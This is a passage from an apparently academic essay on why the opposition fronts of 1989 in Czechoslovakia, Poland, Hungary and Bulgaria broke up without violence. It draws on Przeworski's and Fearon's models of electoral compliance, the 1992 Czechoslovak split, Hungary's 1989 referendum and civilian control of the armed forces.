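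After Mečiar lost his office, his enemies controlled the Slovak government but let him organise and campaign across the country. In the spring of 1992 he alleged that the federal interior ministry had a plan to discredit him and, if necessary, to "liquidate him physically". He was himself fighting accusations about secret police files at the time, and his campaign continued uninterrupted.

In opposition, Mečiar could promise more than the government could. In August 1990 he had said that the country must not split, citing Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union as warnings about nationalism. As late as March 1991 he assured Havel that he supported the federation. After his dismissal he moved between different forms of Slovak "sovereignty" without committing himself to independence, and each new demand made the government's long talks with the Czechs look feeble. His followers were at least as unhappy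 about the economy. In April 1992, 71 per cent of them thought the economic reform was too radical or basically misconceived.

Alexander Dubček, the communist leader of the Prague Spring of 1968 and the best-known Slovak politician abroad, left Public Against Violence in July 1991, complaining that it had drifted to the right. The front became a party only that October, and it took the name Civic Democratic Union in March 1992.

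Innes gives two main reasons why Public Against Violence never recovered. First, its leaders defended a reform that was hurting Slovakia more than the Czech lands, and they dismissed worries about living standards as naive. Second, they seemed more attentive to Prague than to Bratislava on the national question. She adds that they came close to insulting the voters, whose dislike of the reform some of them attributed to "post-Communist panic". For the 1992 election they allied with the Civic Democratic Alliance, which Innes describes as the one mainstream champion of Czech nationalism.

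### The election of June 1992

Each republic's voters chose among that republic's parties, and a party needed at least 5 per cent to win seats.

| Successor party | Front | Share of its republic's vote, federal House of the People | Seats in both federal chambers (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Democratic Party (with a small Christian Democratic ally) | Civic Forum | 33.9% | 85 |
| Civic Democratic Alliance | Civic Forum | under 5% | 0 |
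| Civic Movement | Civic Forum | under 5% | 0 |
| Movement for a Democratic Slovakia | Public Against Violence | 33.5% | 57 |
| Civic Democratic Union | Public Against Violence | 4.0% | 0 |

In the Czech parliament, Klaus's coalition won 76 of the 200 seats with 29.7 per cent of the vote. The Civic Democratic Alliance just got in, with 6 per cent and 14 seats, and joined his government. The Civic Movement received 4.6 per cent and won no seats. The people who had started Civic Forum two and a half years earlier still held the Czech premiership and the foreign ministry on election day, but the vote left them without seats in either parliament.

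The Civic Movement's failure was partly due to the electoral threshold. About a quarter of Czech votes for the House of the People went to lists that won no seats. The Civic Movement would almost certainly have survived as a small party under the rules Poland had used the previous autumn.

Klaus had also prepared better. After a quarrel on the right, his party and the Civic Democratic Alliance signed an agreement in November 1991 that became known as a "non-aggression pact". It also offered the Christian Democratic Party a joint list, and an unpublished annex promised that party one safe place in every region. The Civic Movement meanwhile campaigned "for the rule of law". According to Václav Žák, a former Forum deputy whom Innes interviewed, it had by then lost two-thirds of its members because it opposed the screening law of 1991.

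Gomez blames the Czech dissidents' failure on their lack of organising experience before 1989. This fits the Civic Movement, which did not want to be a party even after it had become one, but it fits the Civic Democratic Alliance less well. Former dissidents also dominated the Alliance, which was small and based in Prague, but it supported the market reform and kept its place in the Czech parliament. Innes puts more weight on what the parties stood for. In her account, Klaus persuaded voters that the reform depended on him and that his rivals' hesitations belonged to the old regime. The Alliance's result doesn't settle which explanation is better, because its margin was narrow and it missed the threshold for the federal parliament.

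Klaus's campaign was hostile to the Civic Movement. In April 1992 he said that "anti-reformist forces" were trying to undo what had happened since November 1989, and his party portrayed the movement as a refuge for crypto-communist utopians, even though its leader, Dienstbier, had spent part of 1979–82 in prison for his work with Charter 77. Still, Klaus's government allowed the movement to continue. It renamed itself the Free Democrats, merged with another small party in 1995 and won about 2 per cent of the vote in 1996.

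Mečiar had a reason to accept defeat that the Civic Movement lacked. When he lost his post in April 1991, polls already suggested that he would win the next election, fourteen months away, so he had every reason to wait. He became premier again in June 1992. The Civic Movement had no such prospect after that election, but its ministers left office just as quietly. Any explanation of the peace that relies on losers expecting to return soon must also account for their departure.

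The fate of the Civic Democratic Union also counts against the idea that holding office protects a faction. Its leaders had used their power in the Slovak parliament to dismiss a rival, and voters removed them from that parliament at the next election. The leaders could see from the polls that they were likely to lose, which might have tempted them to do more than dismiss him.

### Dividing the country

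No party had won federal seats in both republics, and the two largest had opposite aims. Klaus wanted a federal government strong enough to carry through one economic reform, while Mečiar had campaigned for a much looser union. Innes notes that the federal parliament's rules gave minorities a veto, and each man's party now held close to half of its own republic's seats in the upper house. Each party could probably have paralysed the federation but could not run it alone.

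Klaus and Mečiar agreed before the end of June to divide the federation. Národní archiv (2021) attributes the speed of the agreement to their conflict over the federation's powers, since Mečiar could not accept a strong federation without giving up the platform he had just won on. Green Left's *Czechs and Slovaks head for 'velvet divorce'* reported that Klaus turned down the federal premiership and became premier of the Czech republic. His party had already shown that its interests lay in the Czech republic, as most of its leading figures, including Klaus, had stood for the Czech parliament rather than the federal one.

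Over the summer the two sides settled the political, financial, military and diplomatic details of the division. Havel resigned as president in July to protest the Slovak parliament's declaration of sovereignty. When the talks began, the leaders planned to keep the crown as a common currency (The Independent, 1992). The federation ended on 31 December 1992.

In a poll from the first week of July, only 16 per cent of respondents thought separation was the best solution, and in an April survey just 19 per cent of Mečiar's own prospective voters wanted an independent Slovakia. Mečiar had promised a referendum during the campaign, but none took place. Klaus's party claimed that the election had been a vote on the future of the state. Innes rejects this, because both winners had said they favoured a common state and neither electorate could know how the other would vote. She blames the parties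 more than any deep nationalism. In her view, each told voters that its economic policy was incompatible with the common state.

She is probably right that the voters did not choose to separate, but separation suited the two winners very well. Klaus's party had tried to expand into Slovakia early in 1992 but had only 456 members there by May, so it gave up little by leaving. Klaus also no longer needed the consent of Mečiar, who opposed his reform. Mečiar had no serious following in the Czech lands, and he could now govern Slovakia without answering to a finance minister in Prague.

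Solidarity's heirs could not divide their country between them as Klaus and Mečiar did, because there was only one Poland to govern. The division of Czechoslovakia therefore helps to explain why Klaus and Mečiar did not fight each other in 1992, but not why each had earlier left his former colleagues alone. That restraint did not come from two especially scrupulous men either, since Mečiar's later conduct in power helped to keep Slovakia out of the first round of accession talks with the European Union.

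## Why did the losing factions accept defeat at elections?

Mazowiecki resigned as prime minister after his defeat in 1990, and the founders of Civic Forum left office after theirs in 1992. Accepting defeat is routine in an old democracy, but few of these politicians had ever seen a government leave office because it lost an election, and none could be certain that their successors would hold another.

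The best-known explanation of why losers accept defeat comes from Adam Przeworski, a Polish-born political scientist who was writing while the fronts were breaking up. In the first chapter of *Democracy and the Market*, Przeworski (1991) defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". He stressed that every defeat is provisional because the losers can still stand again, bargain over laws, put pressure on officials or go to court. These prospects can make an election self-enforcing even if the losers do not admire democracy. In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results*, Przeworski argued that self-interest is a sufficient explanation and that cultural ones are highly unlikely.

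### What a loser compares

Losing parties can have reason to accept defeat even if nobody votes. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski imagined two parties that decide who governs by tossing a coin, which may be biased. The winner takes the larger share of what the state has to offer and must toss again at the end of the term. The loser might do better in the short run by rebelling, but a rebellion would bring losses and might fail, so waiting can be the better choice if the loser has a decent chance in later tosses. The winner faces a similar choice when the term ends, since refusing to toss again could provoke a revolt. Peace lasts as long as both parties expect more from continuing to toss than from fighting.

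A simple version of the loser's choice fits into one line. Let W be the value of a term in office and L the value of a term out of it. The loser has a chance p of winning each later election. It could instead fight, at a cost c, with a chance q of winning and then holding power for good. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much the party values the next term compared with this one. The party complies if

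L + [d/(1−d)]·[pW + (1−p)L] > qW/(1−d) − c

The left side is the value of the current term in opposition plus the average value of every later term. The right side is the value of holding office forever, multiplied by the chance of getting it, minus what the party loses by fighting. A party that fights and is defeated gets nothing and still bears that loss. Przeworski lists the same factors in words in *How Democracy Works*, a chapter of his 2019 book *Crises of Democracy*.

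The numbers in this example are invented. W is 1 and d is 0.8 throughout.

| Situation | L | p | q | c | Complying is worth | Fighting is worth | The loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.28 | 2.0 | complies |
| Better chance in a fight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.28 | 3.0 | fights |
| Same chance, but a costlier fight | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.28 | 2.0 | complies |
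| No chance at later elections | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | fights |
| No chance at elections and little in a fight | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | complies |
| Better chance in a fight, but a milder defeat | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | complies |

At the starting point, the losing faction needs only about a 31 per cent chance of winning each later election to prefer waiting.

The conditions proposed to explain the peaceful break-ups of 1989 affect different variables. Regular elections raise p. An external anchor mainly raises c, because a faction that seizes power stands to lose aid, trade or a place in an alliance. The absence of an armed faction keeps q low. Each condition makes complying more attractive relative to fighting, and any one may be enough to make a losing faction comply.

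The last row of the table covers how losers are treated. If opposition is bearable, a party may accept defeat even when it would probably win a fight. *How Democracy Works* argues more generally that elections keep the peace when the result matters, but not too much. A purge sets p to zero and makes L very low, so a faction that expects one has little reason to accept defeat.

Patience can make a losing party more likely to fight. Przeworski thinks elections keep the peace by making people look ahead, but a party that looks ahead also sees the years of power a successful coup would bring. In the third row of the table, where d is 0.8, the loser complies. If d rises to 0.9, complying is worth 4.88 and fighting is worth 5.5, so the more patient party fights.

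Fearon (2006) found in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that for both parties to accept elections, each one's chance of winning at the polls must be close enough to its chance of winning a fight. Suppose that fighting would destroy a fifth of what the parties are competing for, and that one party would have a 70 per cent chance of winning. Both will accept elections only if that party wins between 56 and 76 per cent of them. If it wins fewer, it would rather fight, and if it wins more, its opponent would.

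Voting may also help the parties estimate their chances of winning a fight. Przeworski compares it to "flexing muscles", because the count shows each side how many people would fight against it. He adds that this works only while strength depends on numbers. Once trained soldiers do the fighting, a party with few votes but many officers can ignore the count.

The inequality leaves out two things that matter for the fronts. It treats a faction as a single person, but a leader who accepts defeat may not be able to make his followers accept it, and leaders of the 1989 movements had very little control over anyone. It also covers only the loser. A low q keeps a weak faction from rebelling, but it doesn't stop the winner from jailing the faction's members, and may even make it safer for the winner to do so.

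### Hungary's quarrel over a president

Hungary is a useful case because its opposition parties distrusted one another early on and settled their first serious quarrel by a vote. The round table of 1989 had agreed that Hungarians would elect a president before a new parliament. The likely winner was Imre Pozsgay, the most popular of the reform communists. In August, József Antall, who led the Democratic Forum, had proposed a compromise in which the people would elect the first president, parliament would choose later ones, and the office would be largely ceremonial. According to the Budapest Business Journal's *The 'Four Yeses' Referendum and the Election of Árpád Göncz*, five opposition groups and the ruling party signed the agreement. The Free Democrats, Fidesz and a federation of free trade unions refused.

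*The Movement Toward Democratization in Hungary* (Bond, McInturff and Schramm, 1989), a report by an American team that visited that November, notes that every participant in the talks could have vetoed the agreement. The Free Democrats and Fidesz let it pass, then asked voters to overturn the part they disliked, using a provision that the round table had agreed earlier and that was now law. The Los Angeles Times' *Referendum OKd on Presidential Post* reported that they collected more than 200,000 signatures. Parliament set the referendum for 26 November.

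The Forum had signed the agreement and could hardly campaign against it, so it asked its supporters to stay at home. It hoped that turnout would fall below the 50 per cent needed to make the result binding, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary's Vote Battle* explained that week. The government added an "explanation" to the ballot that made a vote to postpone the presidential election look like a vote against the people's right to choose their leaders. Almost 60 per cent voted anyway. The Free Democrats and their allies won the question on the presidency by about 6,000 votes out of 4.3 million. Voters also agreed to dissolve the Workers' Militia, a communist force of 60,000 armed men, which weakened the communists' chances in any future fight.

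The margin was only 6,000 votes, so the losing side had grounds to dispute the result. Pozsgay conceded at a press conference and began counting potential supporters for next time, adding the people who had stayed at home to the 49 per cent who had voted his way. The Forum turned to the parliamentary election, four months away. The way Hungary ran its count may have made the result easier to accept. A member of the Forum sat on the five-person national commission, and Fidesz expected to find observers for nearly all of the country's 11,013 polling stations.

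No faction had much reason to give up on the next election either, since its result was hard to predict. In a poll taken the day before the referendum, 17 per cent of voters supported the Forum, 13 per cent the ex-communist Socialists and 10 per cent the Free Democrats, while 37 per cent did not know. Bond and colleagues thought that the Forum's weaknesses "could be mortal" and that the Free Democrats might lead a governing coalition. They also reported a widely discussed scenario in which the Forum would work with the ex-communists, while the Smallholders, a revived pre-war peasant party, would side with the Free Democrats. Instead, the Forum came first in the spring of 1990, and Antall formed a government with the Smallholders and the Christian Democrats.

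If well-briefed visitors could misjudge the result that badly, the parties themselves could not have known who would lose. This uncertainty is central to Przeworski's account, but he discusses a drawback in *How Democracy Works*. A party may agree to an election because it expects a tolerable result, then lose more than it can bear.

The Free Democrats had some reason to complain in 1990. The figures come from the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Elections Held in 1990*.

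| Party | Share of first-round vote | Constituency seats | List seats | Total (of 386) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian Democratic Forum | 24.7% | 114 | 51 | 165 |
| Alliance of Free Democrats | 21.4% | 35 | 57 | 92 |
| Independent Smallholders | 11.7% | 11 | 32 | 43 |
| Hungarian Socialist Party (ex-communist) | 10.9% | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| Fidesz | 9.0% | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Christian Democratic People's Party | 6.5% | 3 | 18 | 21 |

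The Free Democrats were three points behind the Forum in votes and 73 seats behind in parliament. But the Forum wanted their cooperation, because the round-table deal had left a long list of laws that parliament could change only with a two-thirds majority, which Antall's coalition did not have. Gomez reports that the two parties agreed to shorten the list. In return, the presidency, over which the Free Democrats had taken much trouble, went to one of their members, Árpád Göncz. The office proved valuable in 1992, when Göncz refused Antall's request to dismiss the heads of state radio and television.

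This bargain made defeat more bearable for the Free Democrats, so it raised L. The two parties were soon on very bad terms again, so the bargain is not evidence that they had begun to trust each other. Even so, Antall's government jailed none of its former allies and banned none of their parties. His ministers controlled the police from May 1990, so their conduct counts as restraint only from then.

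The referendum also spared Hungary a direct presidential election like Poland's, and this may have lowered the stakes. Przeworski's 1999 essay puts the expected life of a parliamentary democracy at 72 years and of a presidential one at 21. These figures are averages across very different countries, however, and Poland's election stayed peaceful too.

### Leaving a front instead of fighting for it

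Hungarian law made it easy to start a new party after losing a quarrel. According to Bond and colleagues, ten people with a set of bylaws could register a party with a city judge, and more than forty parties had appeared or revived by November 1989. The law excluded only fascist and anti-Semitic parties. It also gave the opposition parties about $1.6 million a year of the $16.6 million state subsidy, which had once gone entirely to the communists.

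Party lists gave small parties a way into parliament. In 1990 the formerly ruling Socialists and Fidesz each won one constituency. Without the lists, the same votes would have given each party a single deputy.

Such rules also affect quarrels inside a movement. If every seat goes to the candidate with the most votes in a district, and only one opposition candidate in each has a realistic chance, whoever controls the movement controls the nominations. A faction that loses the leadership faces years outside parliament, so it has to keep fighting for the organisation by packing meetings, going to court over the name, or worse. Under proportional rules, it can register a new party, take its best-known people along and return to parliament with 4 or 5 per cent of the vote. Poland had no threshold in 1991, so a faction there could do this with even less.

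An easy exit for the losers should reassure the winners too. A rival who has left cannot retake the leadership at the next congress. He can still take votes, but the winners can campaign against him.

Gomez cautions that in a new democracy the rules are a product of the transition, and that parties may need several elections to learn how the rules work. Both points seem right. Politicians who did not know how large their parties would be had an obvious reason to write rules that helped small ones, so the rules may partly reflect a balance of power that already made a purge difficult. And some of those who left a front misjudged their prospects.

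After its defeat in Bulgaria's founding election, the Union of Democratic Forces (UDF) sat with the renamed communists, the Bulgarian Socialist Party, in an assembly that was to write a constitution. In May 1991 thirty-nine UDF deputies walked out. They wanted new elections at once and refused to accept a constitution from an assembly with a Socialist majority. In July some of them went on hunger strike. Others in the UDF, among them the Social Democrats under Petar Dertliev, preferred to stay and finish the text, which the assembly adopted that month. The radicals won control of the UDF and kept its name. Their opponents ran in the October election on separate lists, as UDF–Centre and UDF–Liberals.

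The Union came first with 34.4 per cent of the vote and 110 of the 240 seats, just ahead of the Socialists, who won 33.1 per cent and 106 seats. UDF–Centre won 3.2 per cent and UDF–Liberals 2.8 per cent, so both missed the 4 per cent threshold, which they would have cleared on a joint list. The split hurt the winners too, because Filip Dimitrov's new government had to rely on the Movement for Rights and Freedoms, a party backed mainly by the Turkish minority. When that party withdrew its support a year later, the government fell.

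Dimitrov's government left alone the people who had broken away. In 1992 prosecutors detained Andrei Lukanov, a former communist prime minister, but he had never belonged to the Union. Dertliev's party returned to parliament in 1997 on a joint list with the Union, which it had earlier left.

Nobody in UDF–Centre could have counted on that in October 1991. Its position, like that of the Civic Movement in Prague a few months later, was close to the row of the example in which p is zero. With the example's other numbers, a loser with no electoral future still complies if its chance of winning a fight is below 30 per cent. Neither party had fighters or a following in the army, so their chance was presumably close to zero. They would probably have accepted defeat whether or not another election was coming, and to that extent Przeworski's account can explain their behaviour without elections.

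### Losers who came back

Defeat was temporary for many of the losers, and by the middle of the decade the communists had gained the most from this. They had also had the most to fear. When Przeworski once told a Polish communist reformer that his party would lose a competitive election, the man answered that the important question was "what we would lose". Przeworski (2014) tells this story in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* to show why a first free election is so frightening for rulers, who cannot know whether defeat will cost them their offices or their lives.

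In Poland the defeated factions lost their offices, and after four years the communist successor party was back in government. The Hungarian Socialists went from 33 seats in 1990 to an absolute majority of 209 in 1994 with about a third of the vote, but still invited the Free Democrats to govern with them. The Bulgarian Socialists won a majority in December 1994. Only the Czech communists, who had not changed their name, stayed out of government for the rest of the decade.

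Within a decade, each of the main parties of the Opposition Roundtable had also spent time both in government and in opposition. The Free Democrats took office four years after losing to the Forum. Fidesz won only 21 seats in 1990 but led the government from 1998. The Forum fell to 38 seats in 1994 and later returned to government as a junior partner of Fidesz.

These returns to power cannot have caused the calm of 1990 and 1991, because they came later. In the model, losers act on the chance they expect of regaining power, and early in the decade they could only guess at it. The returns probably mattered more in later years, because a cabinet that has seen its predecessors come back has good reason not to make a habit of jailing the opposition, since it may soon be in opposition itself.

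Przeworski finds that, in about 3,000 elections since 1788, peaceful changes of government came sooner after a country had its first. Countries took an average of nine elections to reach the first change, 3.4 more to reach the second and 2.3 more to reach the third. Hungary needed only one election after 1990 for its next change, and Poland needed two after 1989. By 2008, sixty-eight countries had still never changed governments peacefully through an election.

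### Did elections cause the restraint or follow from it?

An election depends on people in power who are willing to call it, count the votes honestly and leave if they lose. A sceptic could therefore say that the politicians of 1989 held elections because they had already decided against violence, in which case the elections would explain very little about why the losers accepted defeat.

The order of events gives this some support. Before anyone voted, communists and oppositions had agreed at the round tables not to fight. Wałęsa and Mazowiecki had quarrelled for months before the Sejm prepared a presidential election, and neither had used force. Przeworski himself writes that "Elections alone are not sufficient for conflicts to be resolved through elections." In his data, a country's income predicts the survival of its democracy better than anything else. When he wrote in 1999, no democracy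 had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. His later model, *Democracy as an equilibrium*, explains this by showing that parties in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against the system.

Fearon also asks why the threat of rebellion, if it can force a ruler to hold elections, can't force him to share the benefits of power directly. The parties could divide them according to their strength, without a campaign. Przeworski answers that no agreement can cover everything a government may have to decide, and whoever controls the remaining decisions can use them to weaken the other side. The parties therefore agree on what they can and take turns deciding the rest. Fearon finds elections "bizarrely elaborate" for that purpose. Politicians did sometimes share power directly. Antall's party gave the Free Democrats the presidency, and Klaus and Mečiar split Czechoslovakia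 into two countries and governed one each.

But Fearon also gives what is probably the best reply to the sceptic. In his model, a ruler divides a sum of money among the citizens in each period and keeps the remainder. If enough citizens protest, the ruler falls, but protesting is burdensome and a small protest achieves nothing. If each citizen sees only his own share, nobody can tell whether enough others feel cheated, so nobody protests and the ruler keeps everything. Having an election on a date everyone expects solves this problem. If the ruler cancels the vote, or loses it and stays, everyone finds out at the same time and knows that everyone else has too. A general dislike of violence does not give people such a signal.

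This also helps explain why the winners left weak rivals alone. UDF–Centre could not have defended itself against Dimitrov's government, but if he had struck it off the next ballot, every other party would have known at once that it might be next. Fearon's model shows only that such a deterrent could work. No winner in these countries tried to ban a party from the old front, so the deterrent was not tested in the years after 1989.

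Mečiar's later conduct in power showed that these politicians were not all peaceful by nature. Przeworski's figures on repeated changes of government are weaker evidence against a sceptic who credits the politicians' temperament rather than elections. Przeworski thinks each change of government makes the next easier, but countries with restrained politicians would also have more such changes, even if elections did nothing to restrain them.

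The sceptic is probably right about the founding elections, which followed from decisions not to fight. After that, the prospect of another vote gave Mečiar and the Hungarian Free Democrats a good reason to wait. UDF–Centre and the Civic Movement had little to wait for, and their lack of troops probably mattered more.

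## Why did no faction have an army of its own?

In August 1989 Poland's communists tried to make General Czesław Kiszczak prime minister. *Poland Elects New Government* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1989) reported that Solidarity's deputies voted against him because he had jailed the movement's activists under martial law. He failed to form a cabinet, but six weeks later the same deputies accepted him as interior minister in Mazowiecki's cabinet. According to *Polish Premier Offers Coalition Cabinet* (Los Angeles Times), Wałęsa and President Jaruzelski had agreed that the communists would keep the police and the army. General Florian Siwicki therefore stayed on as defence minister, and for its first ten months the Solidarity government depended on police and soldiers under communist ministers.

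### Who commanded the police and the soldiers

The most important posts changed hands at different times in the two countries.

| Post | Outgoing | Incoming | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, interior minister | Czesław Kiszczak, communist general | Krzysztof Kozłowski, Solidarity senator | 6 July 1990 |
| Poland, defence minister | Florian Siwicki, communist general | Piotr Kołodziejczyk, vice-admiral | 6 July 1990 |
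| Poland, head of the armed forces | Wojciech Jaruzelski | Lech Wałęsa | 22 December 1990 |
| Czechoslovakia, defence minister | Milán Václavík, communist general | Miroslav Vacek, general | 3 December 1989 |
| Czechoslovakia, defence minister | Miroslav Vacek | Luboš Dobrovský, civilian | 18 October 1990 |
| Czechoslovakia, commander-in-chief | Gustáv Husák | Václav Havel | 29 December 1989 |
| Czechoslovakia, interior minister | vacant from 10 December 1989 | Richard Sacher, People's Party | end of December 1989 |
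| Czechoslovakia, interior minister | Richard Sacher | Ján Langoš, Public Against Violence | June 1990 |

Solidarity first entered Poland's defence ministry when two of its intellectuals, Bronisław Komorowski and Janusz Onyszkiewicz, became the first civilian deputy defence ministers. *Central European Civil-Military Relations and NATO Expansion* (Simon, 1995), a study for the US National Defense University, dates this to 3 April 1990, four days before Kaczyński announced that Wałęsa would run for president. Komorowski took over political education in the army, which until then had been the communist party's main channel of influence over soldiers.

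Parliament was watching the ministry as well. The Sejm had a defence commission of twenty members, each of whom could enter any military installation on demand. A separate council, drawn from every party in the Sejm, inspected political activity in the army. Solidarity's politicians had set up both bodies to stop the communists from misusing the army, but they would also have made it hard for one half of Solidarity to misuse it without the other half finding out.

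On 6 July 1990, three months into the quarrel between Wałęsa and Mazowiecki, the Sejm dismissed Kiszczak and appointed Kozłowski and Kołodziejczyk. Mazowiecki was responding to critics of his government's performance, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that some Solidarity activists thought the changes too small. From July until December, Kozłowski, a senator close to Mazowiecki, ran the police and Kołodziejczyk, a naval officer, ran the defence ministry, while the armed forces remained under Jaruzelski.

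In Czechoslovakia the army came closer to intervening. On 23 November 1989 the defence minister, Milán Václavík, gave orders for a possible use of force and urged the party leadership to put the army on alert along with the People's Militia, the party's force of armed factory workers. The leadership fell the next day, and according to Simon the alert never went out. When the Federal Assembly then asked whom the army obeyed, Václavík replied on 29 November that it identified with those "who think well of socialism". He lost his post within days, and his successor, Vacek, told the deputies on 12 December that the army answered to the president under the constitution. The communists lost their militia the same month, when its weapons went to the army and an emergency party congress dissolved it.

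Control of the interior ministry was harder to settle. In February 1948 non-communist ministers had resigned in protest at a communist interior minister who was packing the police with party members, and the communists had then taken over the country. In December 1989 the new government at first left the post of interior minister vacant, and Ján Čarnogurský, just out of prison, headed a commission to oversee the secret police. Richard Sacher of the People's Party, one of the small parties the communists had permitted, then became minister. He and Civic Forum soon disagreed over the secret police files, and his party ran against Civic Forum in the June election. Langoš, of Public Against Violence, replaced him after the election.

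Soviet troops were still in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia when the fronts won their elections, but they took no part in the fronts' later quarrels. By August 1991 only Poland of the three still had Soviet garrisons, and because of them its government criticised the plotters of that month's attempted coup in Moscow only mildly. A secret statute of the Warsaw Pact had given Soviet commanders direct access to the Polish and Czechoslovak armies, and most Czechoslovak officers had trained in the Soviet Union. If anyone outside the national governments could have called on these officers in 1990, it was Moscow rather than a faction leader in Warsaw or Prague.

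### Why an order to arrest a rival would probably have failed

Mazowiecki would have had great difficulty arresting Wałęsa in the autumn of 1990. Kozłowski, his interior minister, would have had to pass the order to policemen who had spent the previous decade arresting members of Solidarity for the communists, and who now depended on Solidarity politicians for their jobs. Wałęsa was the favourite to become president, so a police commander who obeyed would have been arresting the man likely to command the armed forces by Christmas. Wałęsa held no state office before December, so he had no one he could order to arrest Mazowiecki.

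In Prague, the losing faction had formal command of the army. Havel, the commander-in-chief, was close to Palouš, whom Klaus defeated for the leadership of Civic Forum on 13 October 1990. Klaus was finance minister and had no troops. Three days after the vote, Havel received a report from a commission he had set up to investigate the army's conduct in November 1989. The commission found that Vacek and the army command had prepared to act against the demonstrators under the code word "Wave", a plan that included putting army specialists into radio and television. Havel recalled Vacek as defence minister that day and appointed Dobrovský two days later. On 26 October Dobrovský put all 827 employees of the military intelligence service on compulsory leave, because he thought Vacek had screened them too gently. That left Havel's side with a defence minister a few days into the job, officers it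 was investigating, and no working military secret service.

This is an inference from who held which post, since no leader seems to have tried to give such an order. The police would probably have carried out an ordinary warrant with a plausible charge, as the Bulgarian police did when they arrested Lukanov in 1992. But a purge needs people who will keep obeying after the courts, parliament and the prisoner's supporters have objected, and no politician in these countries had reason to expect such obedience in 1990.

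A Polish president might have built such a following later. In April 1992 Jan Parys, Poland's first civilian defence minister, alleged that Wałęsa's office was planning for martial law. He also said Wałęsa had sought the support of General Tadeusz Wilecki, who commanded the Silesian military district, by offering to make him chief of staff. A Sejm commission found the allegations "unfounded", and Parys resigned. In August Wałęsa did appoint Wilecki chief of staff, and Wilecki put colleagues he trusted in command of the military districts. The appointment shows how a president could gain friends in the army through promotions, though it doesn't prove Parys was right.

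In February 1993 Wałęsa proposed a National Guard of 22,000 soldiers under the president, drawn from an interior ministry division. Simon reports that the Sejm's defence committee had already objected that it could not control such a force. The Guard was never created. Poland had no armed faction in these years partly because its politicians repeatedly objected to any force that resembled one.

### Why the fronts had not armed themselves

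The oppositions had good reason to think that taking up arms would ruin them. Hungarian insurgents fought Soviet tanks in 1956 and lost. In 1968 the armies of the Warsaw Pact occupied Czechoslovakia within days, while the Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks. Kramer shows in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that these memories still mattered in 1989. The Soviet leadership had decided that spring not to send troops whatever happened, but it told nobody, not even the communist governments it was abandoning. As far as the opposition knew, a single armed attack on a police station might provoke another Soviet intervention.

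Solidarity had worked on this assumption since 1980. The sociologist Jadwiga Staniszkis called it a "self-limiting revolution" because it demanded free unions and civil rights but did not challenge the party's hold on the state or the alliance with Moscow. The phrase describes the movement's aims, but these were connected to its methods, since a movement that promised not to seize power did not need fighters. When Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981, Solidarity had millions of members but no means of stopping him, so it went underground and published newspapers.

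Some opposition leaders also worried about what weapons would do to the people who used them. In a 1985 prison essay, Adam Michnik warned that people who begin by storming Bastilles end up building new ones. It is hard to say how many activists shared this view and how many simply expected to lose a fight. The difference hardly mattered while the Soviet army seemed ready to intervene, because both beliefs led activists not to take up arms.

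The danger passed quickly, and after that the fronts had no reason to arm. Civic Forum's leader became commander-in-chief only forty days after it was founded. That was too little time to recruit, equip and train a force, and by then the Forum had a claim on the regular army. Solidarity had longer, but it went from being illegal to leading a government between April and September 1989. The fronts also stayed peaceful partly because of their opponents' restraint. If the Czechoslovak army had carried out Václavík's orders, some students in Prague might have looked for guns, and Civic Forum would then have had armed members when it split.

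### What armed struggle does to a coalition

*Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) studies victors who had their own army. It covers social revolutions, in which an uprising from below destroys the old state and the new rulers try to remake society. Levitsky and Way count twenty in the twentieth century, including those in Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. In a Democracy Paradox podcast interview, *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes*, they distinguish these from popular uprisings that change only the government.

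The explanation in *Revolution and Dictatorship* begins with the collapse of the old state. Rebels who take power by force have to build a new army, and they fill it with their own people. They then attack landowners, churches or foreign powers, often recklessly, and provoke a war. Some of these regimes lose the war, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia. Those that survive tend to have a united leadership, a loyal army and no rival organisations left. These are the "three pillars" of a durable dictatorship. According to a 2023 review of the book, only six of its twenty regimes ever had all three.

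Levitsky and Way's theory is about why dictatorships last, not how revolutionaries treat their allies, but its implications for a junior coalition partner are fairly grim. A partner with its own members, newspapers and reputation is a rival organisation, and Way says in the interview that these wars give the ruling party an opportunity to "wipe out alternative centers of power". The partner's disagreements also begin to look like treason when there is an enemy at the border.

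An unarmed coalition may acquire an armed member after it wins. In Iran, clerics, liberals and leftists marched together against the shah. After his fall in 1979, the clerics created the Revolutionary Guard as a force of their own and crushed their former partners within a few years. Levitsky and Way stress how much the war with Iraq strengthened the Guard. The Iranian case makes the Sejm's objections to a presidential National Guard seem more reasonable. It also means the absence of weapons in 1989 cannot fully explain the years that followed.

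In Eastern Europe the state did not collapse, and the fronts had no war to fight. The reviewer objects that Levitsky and Way left out the region's communist regimes for being under foreign control, and argues that most of them had developed all three pillars without a revolution. Poland was the exception because the communists never destroyed its independent organisations. If the reviewer is right, the new leaders inherited armies and police forces that the communists had built to serve their own party. These forces may have been willing to serve a lawful government, but they had no special tie to Klaus, Dienstbier, Wałęsa or Mazowiecki.

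The governing party of Guinea-Bissau, a former Portuguese colony in West Africa, had won power by armed struggle. After independence in 1974, moderates came to dominate the party and reconciled with Portugal. Levitsky and Way use the case to show that revolutionaries who avoid further wars end up with weak regimes. The party split, much as the fronts of 1989 did, but its army had grown out of a guerrilla war, and in 1980 one side of the party overthrew the other in a coup.

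### What happens after unarmed and armed campaigns

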